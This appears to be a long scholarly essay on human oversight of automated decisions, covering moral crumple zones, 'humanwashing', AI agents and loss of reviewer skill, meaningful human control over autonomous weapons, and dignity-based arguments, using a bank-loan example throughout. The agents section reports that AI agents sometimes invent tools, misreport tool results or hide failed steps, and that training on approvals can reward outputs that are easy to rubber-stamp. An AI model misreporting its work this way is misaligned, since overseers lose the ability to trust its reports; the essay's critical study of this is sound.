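One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.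 The managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but they got less attention.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that American certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself leads to an accident, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. A contract stating that "the final decision rests with the lender" gives a software supplier much the same protection.

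The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny. She also describes a case in which the operators weren't blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known, and investigators had spent months on the case before the press took it up. Elish infers that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is public at once and they seemed to have a chance to prevent it. By that reasoning, the loan employee may be less likely to be blamed than a pilot if the bank's discrimination comes to light through a slow statistical inquiry, but more at risk if an angry applicant publishes a letter with the employee's name on it.

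Elish studies how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign blame in a similar way when robots cause accidents. They also recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The helmsmen had not realized which station was steering the ship, because the notice on the screen was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, likewise finds that the failures are often outside the person's control and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating".

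### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse AI developers and some academics of using the phrase "human in the loop" the way companies sometimes use green language to describe polluting products. The phrase suggests safety without specifying what the human does.

They object first to the word "loop". In the robotics of the 1970s and 80s, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and an operator could be part of that circuit. When a bank refuses a loan, nothing returns to the start in this way. The word also blurs the difference between information and control. A manager whom colleagues "keep in the loop" about a project receives the emails and normally does nothing, while an operator in a control loop changes what the machine does. If the bank announces that its employee is in the loop, the applicant may assume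 that the employee influences the decision when the employee is only kept informed of it.

The complaint about circuits is a little pedantic, since people often use dead metaphors without harm. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because suppliers can benefit financially from the phrase. Wilson and colleagues mention a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Suppliers would have had good reason to identify such a role, but no reason to describe it closely.

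The phrase "human in the loop" also reassures the public. A growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, which directly supports the claim that review gives assurance. In-Mind gives the example of two hospitals that use the same AI tool for treatment plans, only one of which has doctors review them. Trusting that hospital more would be sensible if the doctors improved the plans, but patients may do so even if the doctors have no authority to change anything. Whether the assurance is false depends on what the doctors do, so Wilson and colleagues recommend asking, whenever somebody mentions a human in the loop, what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

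### Agents and the loss of skill

So far the employee has had one score and one recommendation to check. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. The bank's agent might collect the applicant's statements, contact their employer, search public records, write a summary and draft the letter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes oversight much harder, and that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it.

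Part of the problem is that an agent produces plans, messages and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and an early mistake carries over into later steps. If the agent cannot open the applicant's payslip and guesses the income, the employee still sees a tidy summary with an income in it. Agents sometimes invent tools, misreport what a tool returned or conceal that a step failed, so their account of their work may mislead the person who relies on it. Agents also keep asking for permission to continue, and people who receive many such requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

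The loss of skill takes longer. An employee who has assessed loans for ten years can recognise an implausible income. If the agent now does the assessing, the employee gets less practice, and a new colleague may never learn. This is a problem for the view that oversight works under the right conditions, because a reviewer who meets all of them now might no longer know enough in two years, even if the screen, the rules and the workload stay the same. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a related drift called "calibration debt", in which people's reliance on a system grows faster than is warranted.

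Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on whether users approve of the results. A tired employee approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, they will train the next version to produce smooth summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The researchers therefore doubt that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary.

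They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is still under way. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Much of the evidence for lost skill is indirect, including research on older kinds of automation, programmers' self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. A more convincing study would follow the same reviewers for two years and compare how many faulty outputs they caught at the beginning and at the end.

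Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi criticise the way companies now build and use agents, but they do not conclude that oversight is hopeless. They propose that the agent present related steps together, so that the employee can judge them as a whole, and that software check whatever needs no judgement. Employees would regularly assess some applications without AI, to keep in practice, and move between tasks before they tire. The bank would make sure that nobody reviews outputs they would benefit from approving. The researchers admit that some of their other proposals, such as timing each review, amount to workplace surveillance.

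Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks that the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. On her account, professionals develop and maintain their expertise by dealing with other people. Oversight therefore depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people whom their decisions affect. A loan employee who is unsure about a file might once have asked a colleague, but a score that looks certain or a fluent written assessment removes the reason to ask. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and she fears that people used to such agreement will tolerate less criticism from colleagues. She wants professionals to help developers select the data and monitor the models, because reviewers at the end of the process have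 repeatedly failed to prevent bias on their own.

Banks's short essay doesn't measure any of this, but it gives a reason to be careful with experiments that test volunteers working alone at a screen. Such experiments may underestimate what experienced colleagues can catch when they share an office. A bank whose reviewers each work through 300 files a day alone at home should not expect them to do better than the volunteers.

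## The view that control means responsiveness to human reasons

The employee who reviews loan decisions is only one of the people who shape what the bank's AI system does. Others choose its data, write the lending rules and decide which applicants it will score. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven therefore look for control in the whole arrangement of people and machines. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, responsiveness to human reasons and traceability to a responsible person, and neither requires anyone to check each output.

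### The weapons talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group named after a rule on reviewing new weapons. The report concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, sets out three elements of meaningful human control in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

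Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because it was vague. It let them discuss what people should do without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous. But they never settled what "meaningful" required, and the United States preferred "appropriate human judgment".

The main talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members first took up the subject in 2013. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

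A review conference followed in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the week. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that by 3:30 in the morning on the last night, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been cut. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

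That same week, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi had called for keeping the technology under human control. Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who presses a button without knowing why is involved in the attack but does not control it.

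Trabucco doubts that even Article 36's three elements amount to a distinct standard. The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather relevant information. Requiring a person to start every attack gives up the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. Accountability matters after an attack, so in her view it does not affect how the weapon behaves. She would look for control throughout the weapon's life. Developers set the limits of what it can do, and planners can keep it out of cities. An operator's control at the last stage depends on earlier choices, including how the operator's screen is designed. An operator told that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may decide differently from one told that there is a 5% chance it is not.

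### Guidance control

If so many people contribute, it is unclear which contributions count as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, address this with a theory of when people control their own actions, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain moral responsibility. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that a person can be responsible for an action even if prior causes fully explain it.

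The choice of a compatibilist theory matters. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires a special human power to escape the influence of causes. If they are right, handing a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it, because the machine lacks that power. Compatibilists hold that responsibility depends on the kind of process that produced the decision, and a process that includes a machine might be of the right kind.

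Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. One of its two conditions is that the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, the process must lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act or not to act, and to behave accordingly. Somebody with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street, know that they ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, because their decision-making does not respond to a reason they accept.

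The process must also be the person's own. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the toss as their way of deciding, so they cannot shift the blame for the result onto it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but does not meet this condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

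Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an AI system as part of people's decision-making process, much as some philosophers count a notebook as part of its owner's memory. If a bank uses a scoring system to make lending decisions, the two conditions apply to the staff and the software together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call responsiveness to reasons in this combined system "tracking" and ownership "tracing".

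### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan watches Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and concludes that he is this year's champion. In fact rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year's final too. The fan's belief is true, and the fan had good grounds for it, but most people would not call it knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the facts in both directions:

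- If the statement were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the statement were true, the person would believe it.

A weapon system should report children near a target if and only if they are there, in varied surroundings and not just those where engineers tested it.

A system can give correct outputs without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures contained snow. A reviewer who checked its answers on similar pictures would have found nothing wrong, but the classifier would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

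A system is under human control only if it tracks the moral reasons of the relevant people as well as the facts. Suppose a bank decides that a year off work to nurse a parent should no longer count against an applicant. If its system still marks applicants down for the gap in income, the system has stopped tracking the bank's reasons, even though the software works as its engineers intended. Probabilistic systems can still meet this condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be.

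The reasons can come from people other than the person at the controls. An automated car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, even if its driver interprets them in an unusual way. People can also make it easier for a system to track reasons by changing its surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it drives only in lanes without cyclists.

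### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be unable to control the car at that moment. Most people still hold the driver responsible, because they trace the accident back to an earlier, sober choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to outcomes with many contributors. A pilot should check before take-off that the plane's systems will let them act as they should in an emergency. But the pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed in their duties, the responsibility may trace back to them. Designers should also build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

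The tracing condition requires at least one person, in the system's design or use, who is in a position to understand two things:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No individual understands both, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

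This partly answers Trabucco's complaint that accountability comes too late to affect a weapon's behaviour. Tracing is supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify somebody to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers need psychological evidence on whether people who expect blame take more care.

### A signature on every file

Suppose the loan employee approves all 300 of the system's recommendations in a day. The bank's policy forbids staff to count an applicant's address against them, but the system gives weight to the postcode. It recommends rejecting one applicant, but would have recommended the loan if they had lived across the river with the same income and payment record. So the system fails to track a reason that the bank regards as important.

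The employee knows that applicants may blame them, but doesn't know about the postcode. An engineer at the supplier knows about it, but regards the bank's employee as the decision-maker. If nobody else understands both the system and their own responsibility, tracing fails as well. The system is not under meaningful human control, even though a human has approved every output.

A second bank might do better with far less human review. It uses its system only for small loans to people with steady salaries. A credit committee has written down which facts may count and why. Engineers have changed those facts one at a time in thousands of old files to check whether the recommendations change when they should, and only then. If an applicant mentions illness, caring duties or anything else unusual, the file goes to a person. The head of lending has studied the tests, can stop the system, and accepts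 that applicants may blame her for its mistakes. Although no human reads most of the files, this arrangement plausibly meets both conditions.

The legal conclusion might differ, because most of the second bank's refusals would still count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank also does less well on the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer, because when the system wrongly refuses an ordinary salaried applicant, nobody finds out in time to prevent it. The bank controls how its system treats applicants in general, but it can still wrong one of them without anybody noticing.

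### Three roles for the human

Writers on weapons have the same disagreement about whether a person must decide on each attack. Critics including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro doubt that robots can make the judgements the laws of war require. Asaro thinks a human operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following procedures such as NATO's when they plan an operation.

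Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that commanders could carry out those procedures. Before using an autonomous drone, a general would have to consider its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with it. The general may be unable to consider all this, even with an official duty to do so.

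The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start by identifying three roles for the human, all of which somebody must fill.

As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. Machines make mistakes that people would not. In tests with misleading images, recognition systems have identified school buses as ostriches. So a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average might still make some that any soldier would have prevented.

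As an *accountability attractor*, the human ensures that somebody can be criminally responsible if the weapon breaks international law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If the weapon made a bizarre error, the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers could all plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation would make up for the lack of criminal responsibility, because criminal law also serves to condemn the act.

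As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This role comes from a concern for dignity.

To put the roles into practice, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of five levels from Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
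3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

They want the first two levels to be the default, with exceptions only where states agree on them for particular weapons and uses. A person who can abort might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. They are much more worried about a weapon that can circle for hours looking for enemy radar, because somebody may move the radar next to a school after the launch.

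A bank's case review is usually at the third level, where a person approves what the program selects. Loans may not need the same default as air strikes, but the three roles help show what goes wrong when a bank fills only one of them. An employee who signs every refusal attracts accountability. If they cannot spot or stop a bad decision, they are what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule this out by requiring the human to fill all three roles.

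### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army had reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to Abraham anonymously. One said they would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, but did not require them to examine the intelligence behind the system's choices.

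The army rejected this account, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

If the officers' account is accurate, this was review at the third level. For 1,000 names, it would take

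1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours, and at an error rate of 10% roughly 100 of the names would be wrong. Checking that the target is a man finds an error only if the system has marked a woman. It cannot help a man whom the system marked because he was using a militant's old phone. The officers could hardly have acted as fail-safes, though each of them approved the attacks.

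It is less clear whether the system was under meaningful human control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. They discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad ones, and the attack traces back to someone who understands what they are doing. The same reasoning would apply to Israeli commanders if they knew the error rate and accepted it. The short review would then reflect their choice, and they would be mainly responsible, rather than an officer who had 20 seconds.

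This is a sensible way to assign blame, but control in this sense gives the people affected by a system little assurance about how they will be treated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves regard control as necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good.

### What human control solves

The philosopher Linda Eggert separates three problems in the debate about meaningful human control, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility. They closely match three objections to autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report: machines will break the laws of war, it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and nobody will be responsible when something goes wrong. Human control helps with some of these problems more than others.

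Compliance is judged by results, so human control can improve or worsen it, depending on whether the humans follow the rules better than the machine would. A weapon under perfect control will carry out an unlawful order, and a lending system will discriminate if the manager who controls it wants to deny loans to an ethnic minority. For this problem, it is better to ask which combination of people and machines breaks the rules least often, and the answer may differ between a missile defence system and a loan office.

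The dignity problem seems to call for a human more directly, because if the wrong is letting a machine decide, then a person has to decide. However, an officer who spends 20 seconds on somebody, mostly checking whether they are male, has barely considered them as a person. A human decision may be necessary for respect, but the kind of decision also matters a great deal.

Control helps most with responsibility, since tracing requires a person whom others can fairly blame. But there are alternatives even here. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, some forms of legal liability require only a simple causal connection to the harm. Lawmakers could make banks pay for every discriminatory loan refusal, whether or not anybody understood the system. A rejected applicant might be satisfied with the loan and some compensation, but the family of somebody killed by mistake would have better reason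 to want an individual to answer for it.

### Whose reasons, and how to tell

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the *relevant* human reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons those are. They say people who agree on the theory can still disagree about whether a system is under control, because they disagree about which norms it should follow.

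This creates a dilemma for the view. Suppose the bank's directors privately want to avoid lending in a poor district, and the system produces decisions that do so. If the directors' reasons are the relevant ones, the system tracks them well, and control offers the applicants no protection. If the relevant reasons are those of the lawmakers who banned discrimination, the system fails to track them, but then the law is what distinguishes acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. The ruthless commander example suggests the first reading, while the example of the car that follows traffic law rather than its driver's preferences suggests the second.

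It is probably better to decide openly, for each use, which reasons a system should respond to. A regulator could require a lending system to respond first to non-discrimination law, and to the bank's commercial policy only where that law allows. The theory can then be used to keep outputs within social standards, though it can't determine what those standards should be.

Measuring tracking is possible up to a point. The bank could take 1,000 old files, change only the postcode in each and run them again. If 60 recommendations changed, the postcode would be decisive in

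60 / 1,000 = 0.06,

or 6% of the files. Somebody would still have to say whether 6% is too much. A result of zero would not settle the matter either, because the system might infer the district from the shops in the applicant's bank statements, which the test left unchanged. And the bank can test only for reasons that somebody has thought of. If nobody has thought about applicants who support relatives abroad, nobody will alter that line in the file.

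Tracing is easier to check, at least roughly. The bank could show the head of lending fifty unfamiliar files and ask her to predict where the system will go wrong. It could also ask each person involved separately who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. If the engineer names the employee, the employee names the manager and the manager names the supplier, the system fails the check.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think their account applies to automated decisions made with machine learning, and wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity and privacy are at stake. The account suits lending even better than war in one respect, because tracking concerns how a system would behave across many cases and so covers discrimination that someone reviewing one file at a time would miss.

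Other parts of the account are harder to apply to a bank. An army has a chain of command and a body of law that lists many of the relevant considerations, such as whether a target is a combatant and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A bank buys its system from a supplier with its own interests, and fair lending law defines less clearly how much unequal treatment is too much. A bank can also reverse most of its mistakes, so relying on complaints and later corrections is more reasonable than it would be in war.

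A different difficulty arises in medicine, where a hospital might use a system that recommends whichever treatment offers the longest expected survival. The system could track the hospital's reasons perfectly, and a senior doctor could understand it and accept responsibility for it. But a patient may prefer a few good months at home to a longer time on a ward. The theory can allow for this by counting the patient's reasons among the relevant ones, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a care robot should respond to its user's distress. The hospital would then have to find out what each patient wants, usually by having somebody talk to them.

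## The view that dignity requires more than an acceptable output

Suppose the hospital's system could predict from a patient's records that she would rather go home. The hospital could then give her the treatment she wanted without talking to her, but many people would still think it had wronged her by not asking. Some lawyers and philosophers hold more generally that an organisation can violate somebody's dignity by the way it reaches a decision, even if the decision itself is accurate, lawful and fair.

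### Content and process

A bank's AI-written refusal letter can offend an applicant's dignity through its content, for example by telling a single mother that people like her should learn to live within their means. An employee who reads the letter before it goes out can see the insult and delete it without knowing how the system works.

Suppose two banks send an applicant the same polite letter, refusing her a loan because her income is irregular. At the first bank, an employee read her file, phoned her about a gap in her earnings, considered her answer and decided that the loan was too risky. At the second, a system compared her score with a threshold, and nobody thought about her. If the second bank wronged her, it did so through its process, which a reviewer cannot identify from the letter alone. The letter may even mislead the reviewer, since a system can write "we have carefully considered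 your circumstances" whether or not anyone has.

A bank can also demean an applicant it has considered. For example, a clerk might listen to her for an hour and then write her an insulting letter. Deleting the insult would correct that wrong, but no edit to the second bank's letter would change the fact that nobody considered the applicant.

### The object formula

German constitutional law has a well-known test for wrongs of process, which lawyers call the object formula. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The court held that the duty to respect human dignity generally rules out turning a person into "a mere object of the state". The state violates this principle when its treatment of people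 calls into question their status as conscious subjects or as bearers of rights. The court mentions disparagement and stigmatisation separately, and these are closer to what a demeaning letter does.

Its argument about the passengers runs roughly as follows:

1. The state may not treat people as mere objects.
2. The passengers cannot influence what happens to them, and the state would decide alone whether they live and kill them as a means of saving others.
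3. To do this is to treat them as mere objects.
4. So the state may not authorise the shooting, even to save people on the ground.

The court rejected the reply that the passengers were doomed anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. But it held that shooting down a plane that carries only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because this would hold them accountable for what they had chosen to do, and they could prevent it by turning away. So whether the same act violates dignity depends on whether the state is responding to the conduct of the people on board.

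This helps the loan applicant a little. A refusal based on her own missed payments treats her more as a subject than one based on her neighbours' defaults. But the court decides such questions case by case, and refusing a loan is very different from shooting down a plane. The judgment also does not directly support the idea that a human must decide, because a minister would have given the order, and the passengers would still have been treated as objects however carefully the minister considered the matter.

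### Killing by machine

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought that the machine was itself part of the problem. He objected to autonomous weapons even if they could follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, some states have taken up his reasoning at the weapons talks. One can set it out like this:

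1. People have a right to dignity even when somebody may lawfully kill them.
2. Respect for that right requires that they can at least appeal to the attacker's humanity, even if the appeal fails.
3. Nobody can appeal to the humanity of a machine.
4. So a machine that kills without human control violates its target's dignity.

Heyns said that such killing also compromises the dignity of the people in whose name it happens, because they give up the chance to act as moral agents. He wanted human control to become a guiding principle for AI in general, with weapons as the test case.

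Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. To judge whether a civilian has become a legitimate target, somebody has to interpret what that person did, what harm it caused and which side it was meant to help. In his view, justice requires whoever decides to weigh the evidence, consider other interpretations and reach an informed opinion. Asaro holds that only human reason can do this, and concludes that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

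The two arguments have different requirements. A bank could meet Asaro's by having an employee who studies each file carefully and never speaks to anyone. Heyns's argument would still count against the bank, because the applicant would have nobody to appeal to.

### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might obey the law better than soldiers, and object to them anyway. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along it half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot. He didn't, partly because of the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky argue:

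1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to.
2. A human soldier can therefore hold back, out of pity, principle or whim, while a machine that attacks whatever the law allows cannot.
3. Dignity includes agency, which involves both being able to choose and believing that one's fate is not fixed in advance.
4. A machine that attacks without human control takes the choice from the soldier and the hope from the target.
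5. So its use offends human dignity, even if it breaks no rule of war.

They concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might be justified despite this argument, and that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken the argument.

The first two premises fit banks surprisingly well. A bank is often free to lend to an applicant who falls just below its threshold, and an employee who learns why the applicant had one bad year can take a chance on her. A system that refuses everyone below the threshold always uses the bank's full freedom to refuse. The third premise is harder to apply to banks, because an applicant who can try three others has little reason to feel that one refusal settles her future.

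### A right to a human decision

In civil life, the demand for a human decider usually takes the form of a right, and the best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, sets out the case for such a right before rejecting it. He begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells. The authorities denied Taylor federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

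The grounds that Huq examines combine into an argument like this:

1. People should be able to contribute what they know to a decision that seriously affects them.
2. The decision should rest on reasons, and on their own behaviour or merits rather than a group's.
3. A fully automated decision leaves no room for their contribution, gives no reasons and relies on patterns in groups.
4. So people should have a right to a human decision.

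Huq notes that people choose the data and the design of every such system, so in a weak sense every decision already involves humans. The right therefore means something only if it guarantees human judgement after the system has classified the person.

He doubts each premise. Officials and courts often act without giving reasons, and designers build reasons into a system when they decide what it should take into account. Systems can also use evidence about an individual, and human officials often rely on generalisations.

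But Huq sees some merit in the complaint about groups. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now, while a friend walking past sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. Huq thinks this difference matters little for predictions, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial. He thinks it matters more when the state holds somebody responsible for a past act, because punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did.

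Huq considers this too narrow a basis for a general right, but it may still be a good basis for a limited one. A person whom an agency accuses of benefit fraud because people like them often cheat has a serious grievance, even if the accusation is probably correct. A borrower with a low credit score has a weaker grievance, as long as the bank treats the score as a forecast rather than an accusation.

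Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Critics of a right to a human decision have mostly attacked the moral claim for that right.

### Whether dignity is too vague

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they offend dignity. But she warns campaigners against relying on dignity alone, because its meaning varies between cultures and periods, and because other weapons that cause extreme suffering offend it too. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants.

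The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose objections Sharkey reports, wants to use the word much more sparingly. In his view, dignity gives each individual a few minimum rights:

- not to suffer severe humiliation;
- to have some freedom of action and decision;
- to receive help in severe need;
- to have a minimum quality of life;
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

Autonomous weapons could violate these rights by making civilians live in dread, but so could missiles that a human controls remotely. Birnbacher denies that a decision is demeaning just because a machine makes it. Under his list of rights, an ordinary automated loan refusal would probably not violate anyone's dignity.

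A defender can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that fairness is vague too, yet few people conclude that reviewers should ignore it. Some apparent contradictions also have solutions. Sharkey mentions a well-known puzzle about prisoners in concentration camps, who seem to have lost their dignity even though nobody can take it away. The German court answers that people always keep their dignity, but others can violate the claim to respect that comes with it.

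Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, also give a tactical reason to put dignity first. If campaigners object only that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, they lose their objection once the weapons can. A campaign against credit scoring that objected only to inaccurate scores would have the same problem. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that the case against autonomous weapons as evil in themselves has weaker foundations than some critics have claimed, but strong enough ones to require a ban.

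Birnbacher's denial is harder to answer, because a reply must explain exactly what is demeaning about a machine's decision. In war, a plausible reply is that the target's life depends on something that cannot grasp what a life is worth. This reply is less convincing when less is at stake. A vending machine that rejects a coin demeans nobody, and a machine's decision about a loan falls somewhere between these two cases.

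### Whether a person would treat people better

Huq points out that human deciders can be humiliating. Someone who asks for welfare may have to describe their failures to a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a few minutes and may simply dislike them. An impersonal machine might spare them that. If wrongly refusing someone is itself disrespectful, a more accurate machine would also disrespect fewer people. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave up a highly effective system for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

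Adding a human to check the machine may not help either. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials review them all, correct 200 of the errors and wrongly overturn 4% of the 9,500 sound decisions. The number of errors is now

500 − 200 + 0.04 × 9,500 = 680.

Huq thinks this is a realistic danger, and cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made its predictions less accurate. He also cites a 2005 Supreme Court ruling that freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, after which differences between judges grew sharply. (The sentencing example is weaker, since two judges can differ without either of them making a mistake.)

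Huq thinks that reviewing only the refusals would not solve the problem. Catherine Taylor would appeal, but so would the people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who were correctly refused and hope an official will reverse the decision. Wealthier and better-informed people would probably appeal more often. He therefore prefers a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, and he would repair the system instead of individual cases.

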